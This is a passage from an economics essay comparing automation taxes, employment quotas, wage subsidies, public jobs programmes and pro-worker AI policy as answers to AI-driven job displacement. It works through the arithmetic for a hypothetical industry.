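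Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, make fewer assumptions about how firms produce things. They calculate the best tax from estimates of how robots change wages at different income levels. Using American evidence, they put it at 3.78% to 6.42% of a robot's value in their April 2022 draft. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, reports a later range of 1% to 3.7%. Werning told him that people who want a steep tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". The best tax may fall as robots spread, because each additional robot does less to increase inequality.

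A 5% tax would add 20 cents to a $4 unit of AI work and would save no jobs in the invented industry. The 30% quota in effect adds $10.80 to the same unit, a tax of 270%. These studies support taxing automation in principle, but not a burden this large. But their low figures partly reflect the modest effects of past robots. In one of the studies that Costinot and Werning drew on, the spread of robots between 1990 and 2007 lowered American wages by only about 0.4%. AI could affect wages much more, in which case the calculation would need new estimates.

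Falk and Tsoukalas offer a reason for a larger tax. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, so every firm in the market loses sales. A firm with six equal rivals gets all the savings from its layoffs but bears only a seventh of the lost sales. Firms therefore automate more than is good even for their own profits, and no firm gains by holding back alone.

The tax that corrects this excess automation is ℓ(1 − 1/N) for each automated task, where N is the number of firms and ℓ is the spending that the market loses. In the model, ℓ is λ(1 − η)w, where w is the wage, λ is the share of income that workers spend in the market, and η is the share of lost income that new jobs or benefits replace. In one example, λ is 0.5, η is 0.3 and AI costs 30% of the wage. With many competing firms, automation is then twice the level that would maximise their joint profits.

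Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies and find that only a tax on automation corrects the problem completely. A basic income does not change the incentive to automate, because people receive it whether or not a firm replaces anyone. Retraining and income support for displaced workers help because both let those workers recover some of their lost income. The comparison does not include a quota. Because all firms in the model are alike, a legal limit on automation at the right level would save as many jobs as the tax. However, the limit would raise no money for people who lost their jobs, and legislators would need the same information to set it as they would to set the tax.

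In the invented industry, the argument does not favour keeping people. With the same λ and η, each hour of automation saves $36 and loses the market $14 in sales, so firms would still automate everything if they could agree on a joint policy. The corrective tax for seven firms would be $12, which would raise the cost of AI to $16, well below the $40 wage. Restraint would raise the firms' joint profits only if the market lost more than $36 of spending for every $40 of wages cut. For that to happen, displaced workers would have to have spent nearly all their pay in that one industry and then have almost no income.

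The model covers one industry and one period, and it does not include a central bank that responds to falling demand. Falk and Tsoukalas think including more industries would make the problem worse. They also expect the right tax to shrink as people find new work, and warn that a tax in one country could push automation abroad.

They contrast their argument with one by the economists Beraja and Zorzi, who in 2025 found automation excessive for a different reason. Displaced workers often cannot borrow enough to live on while they move to new jobs, and firms ignore this hardship when they automate. Slowing automation would give these workers more time. Loans or better unemployment benefits would do the same without raising the cost of production. If this is the main problem, it justifies a temporary quota at most, and only where the government cannot get money to people directly.

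Governments have little experience with robot taxes. South Korea's policy, which some call the first, only reduced a tax break for investment in automation. Faivre and Cen cite a study suggesting that it could be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

A milder reform would be to tax human work and software equally. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) recommends this. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) document that the United States taxes human work more heavily and examine whether this leads to too much automation. If payroll tax made up $3 of the $40 wage cost, abolishing it would still leave people $33 more expensive than AI. The reform would not save that job, but it could save one where AI is only $2 cheaper.

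### Wage subsidies and public jobs

To save a job in the hypothetical industry, a subsidy would have to cover the same $36 an hour as the quota. Subsidies cost less per job only because they save different jobs. The $72,000 a year needed to save one job in that industry could instead keep six people in jobs where AI is $6 an hour cheaper. A flat subsidy of $6 an hour would save such jobs without anyone having to identify them.

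But the government also pays for people whom firms would have employed anyway. If five of those six would have kept their jobs regardless, the $72,000 saves only one job, as it would under the quota. A quota has an advantage here because it costs nothing at firms that already employ enough people to meet it.

Leicht and Ball suggest a subsidy for young workers, which they want governments to prepare now and introduce if junior jobs keep disappearing. It would cover, for example, 50% of a new worker's wage, fall by ten percentage points a year and end after five years. The scheme itself might expire after a decade. If the wage were $40 an hour, the employer would pay $20 in the first year, then $24, $28, $32 and $36. A firm would hire a beginner whose work was worth $20 an hour if it expected that value to rise by about $4 a year. The subsidy would favour junior jobs in which people learn.

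The subsidy would cost $120,000 per full-time worker over the five years if the state paid half the wage. But Leicht and Ball describe it as a tax deduction, and an extra deduction worth half the wage would save a firm only about $4 an hour at the American corporate rate of 21%.

Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, prefers public employment. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (The American Prospect, 2026), he proposes taxing AI companies on the tokens they process and the computing power they use, with a higher rate when the customer is a large corporation. The tax would fund a programme inspired by the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of Americans during the Depression. The government would adjust the tax rate so that the programme created jobs as fast as AI eliminated them.

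A public job does not have to produce much to add more to the economy than a quota job. If a quota keeps someone in a $40-an-hour job that AI would do for $4, the work it keeps is worth $4 an hour. Someone paid the same $40 to repair bridges or care for old people adds more as long as that work is worth more than $4 an hour plus the cost of organising it. If supervision and materials cost $10 an hour, the work must be worth more than $14.

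Paying for the programme is harder. The AI that replaces one worker costs $8,000 a year. To fund a new $80,000 job from that AI alone, the tax would have to raise its cost from $4 to $44 an hour, and the firm would then keep the original worker. So the tax would also have to cover AI that replaces nobody, or the public jobs would have to pay less. Casar calls slower adoption "a feature as much as a bug", but a job saved by a tax on AI raises production costs as much as a job saved by a quota.

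Leicht and Ball object that a tax on tokens also falls on firms that buy AI to make their employees more productive. They would raise the corporate income tax instead, because nobody yet knows which companies will profit most from AI. They list job guarantees among the laws that freeze the labour market, but that criticism applies less to Casar's programme than to a quota, because the programme would move people into different work.

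### Changing what AI does

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want governments to encourage AI that makes people's skills more valuable. One tool they imagine for aircraft maintenance would help trained mechanics do more with their training by suggesting tests and providing realistic practice cases. Another would show an untrained person exactly which screws to turn. Either tool could make maintenance cheaper, but the second would make the mechanic's training unnecessary.

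Acemoglu and colleagues argue that firms invest too little in technology that supports workers rather than replacing them. Workers with scarce skills can demand a share of the profits, so managers may prefer software that makes those workers replaceable, even if it is less productive. Governments have some influence over this choice as customers. Public insurance pays for 43% of American health spending, for example, and could favour tools that support nurses. A 2009 law set a precedent by introducing payments and penalties to encourage the use of electronic health records. The share of American hospitals with such records then rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade.

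This approach would also make a quota cheaper, because firms lose less by keeping people whose work is worth more. A quota might also increase demand for such tools, because a firm that has to keep people has a reason to make them useful. But some quotas would conflict with this approach. Acemoglu and colleagues want looser licensing rules so that nurses with good software can do more of what doctors do now, and reserving that work for doctors would prevent this.

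Their proposal takes years to work and depends on AI continuing to need human judgement. They expect AI to be more useful as a collaborator than as a replacement because it is too unreliable to work unsupervised, but that argument gets weaker as AI becomes more reliable.

### Whether a quota would preserve bargaining power

Income support, subsidies and public jobs all depend on a government willing to pay for them. The political case for a quota starts from the worry that governments will not stay willing. Governments have invested in schools and health partly because they needed healthy, educated people to work, pay taxes and defend the country. If AI did the work, a government could live on revenue from a few companies, as some governments live on oil, and its citizens could no longer pressure it by striking. A quota would supposedly keep governments dependent on their citizens by keeping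 people in work.

Oil states show the danger is real but not inevitable. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its citizens have shared in the wealth. Oman and Equatorial Guinea have both had long periods of autocratic rule and similar resource income per person, but by 2010 child mortality was about 9 per thousand in Oman and 109 in Equatorial Guinea. How citizens fare depends on political institutions and the threats rulers face, as well as on the source of the money.

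A quota would make strikes more powerful in one respect. If a firm must have people do at least three of every ten units of work and all its workers walk out, it cannot lawfully do any work, even though AI could do all of it. But the government could end the strike's effect by suspending the quota for a week, an option it lacks when the strikers are the only people who know how to do the job.

Taxes would give workers even less leverage. On each unit that sells for $14.80, a 25% income tax on the $12 of wages raises $3. Replacing the quota with a tax on AI that left the price unchanged would raise $10.80, so the government would have a strong financial reason to make the workers unnecessary.

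A quota cannot protect people from a government that no longer cares about them, because that government would have to enforce it. It could still make such a government less likely. Workers in protected jobs have a reason to vote and campaign against repeal, and people who meet every day at work can organise more easily than people who receive payments at home. American locomotive firemen kept their jobs on diesels for 35 years with the help of a strong union. But pensioners also defend their benefits effectively, even though nobody needs their labour.

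Ownership is another possible source of power. Restrepo suggests treating computing as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns widely. A later government could take those returns away too, but people might fight harder to keep something they owned than a job that existed only because of a regulation.

People would have more leverage in posts such as running a power grid or commanding troops, where removing them quickly would be dangerous even after the law had changed. Reserving 10,000 such posts for people would add about $720 million a year to costs if each cost as much as the job in the example, a hundredth of the cost of keeping a million ordinary jobs. But only the 10,000 people in those posts would have the leverage, and everyone else would have to trust them to use it well.
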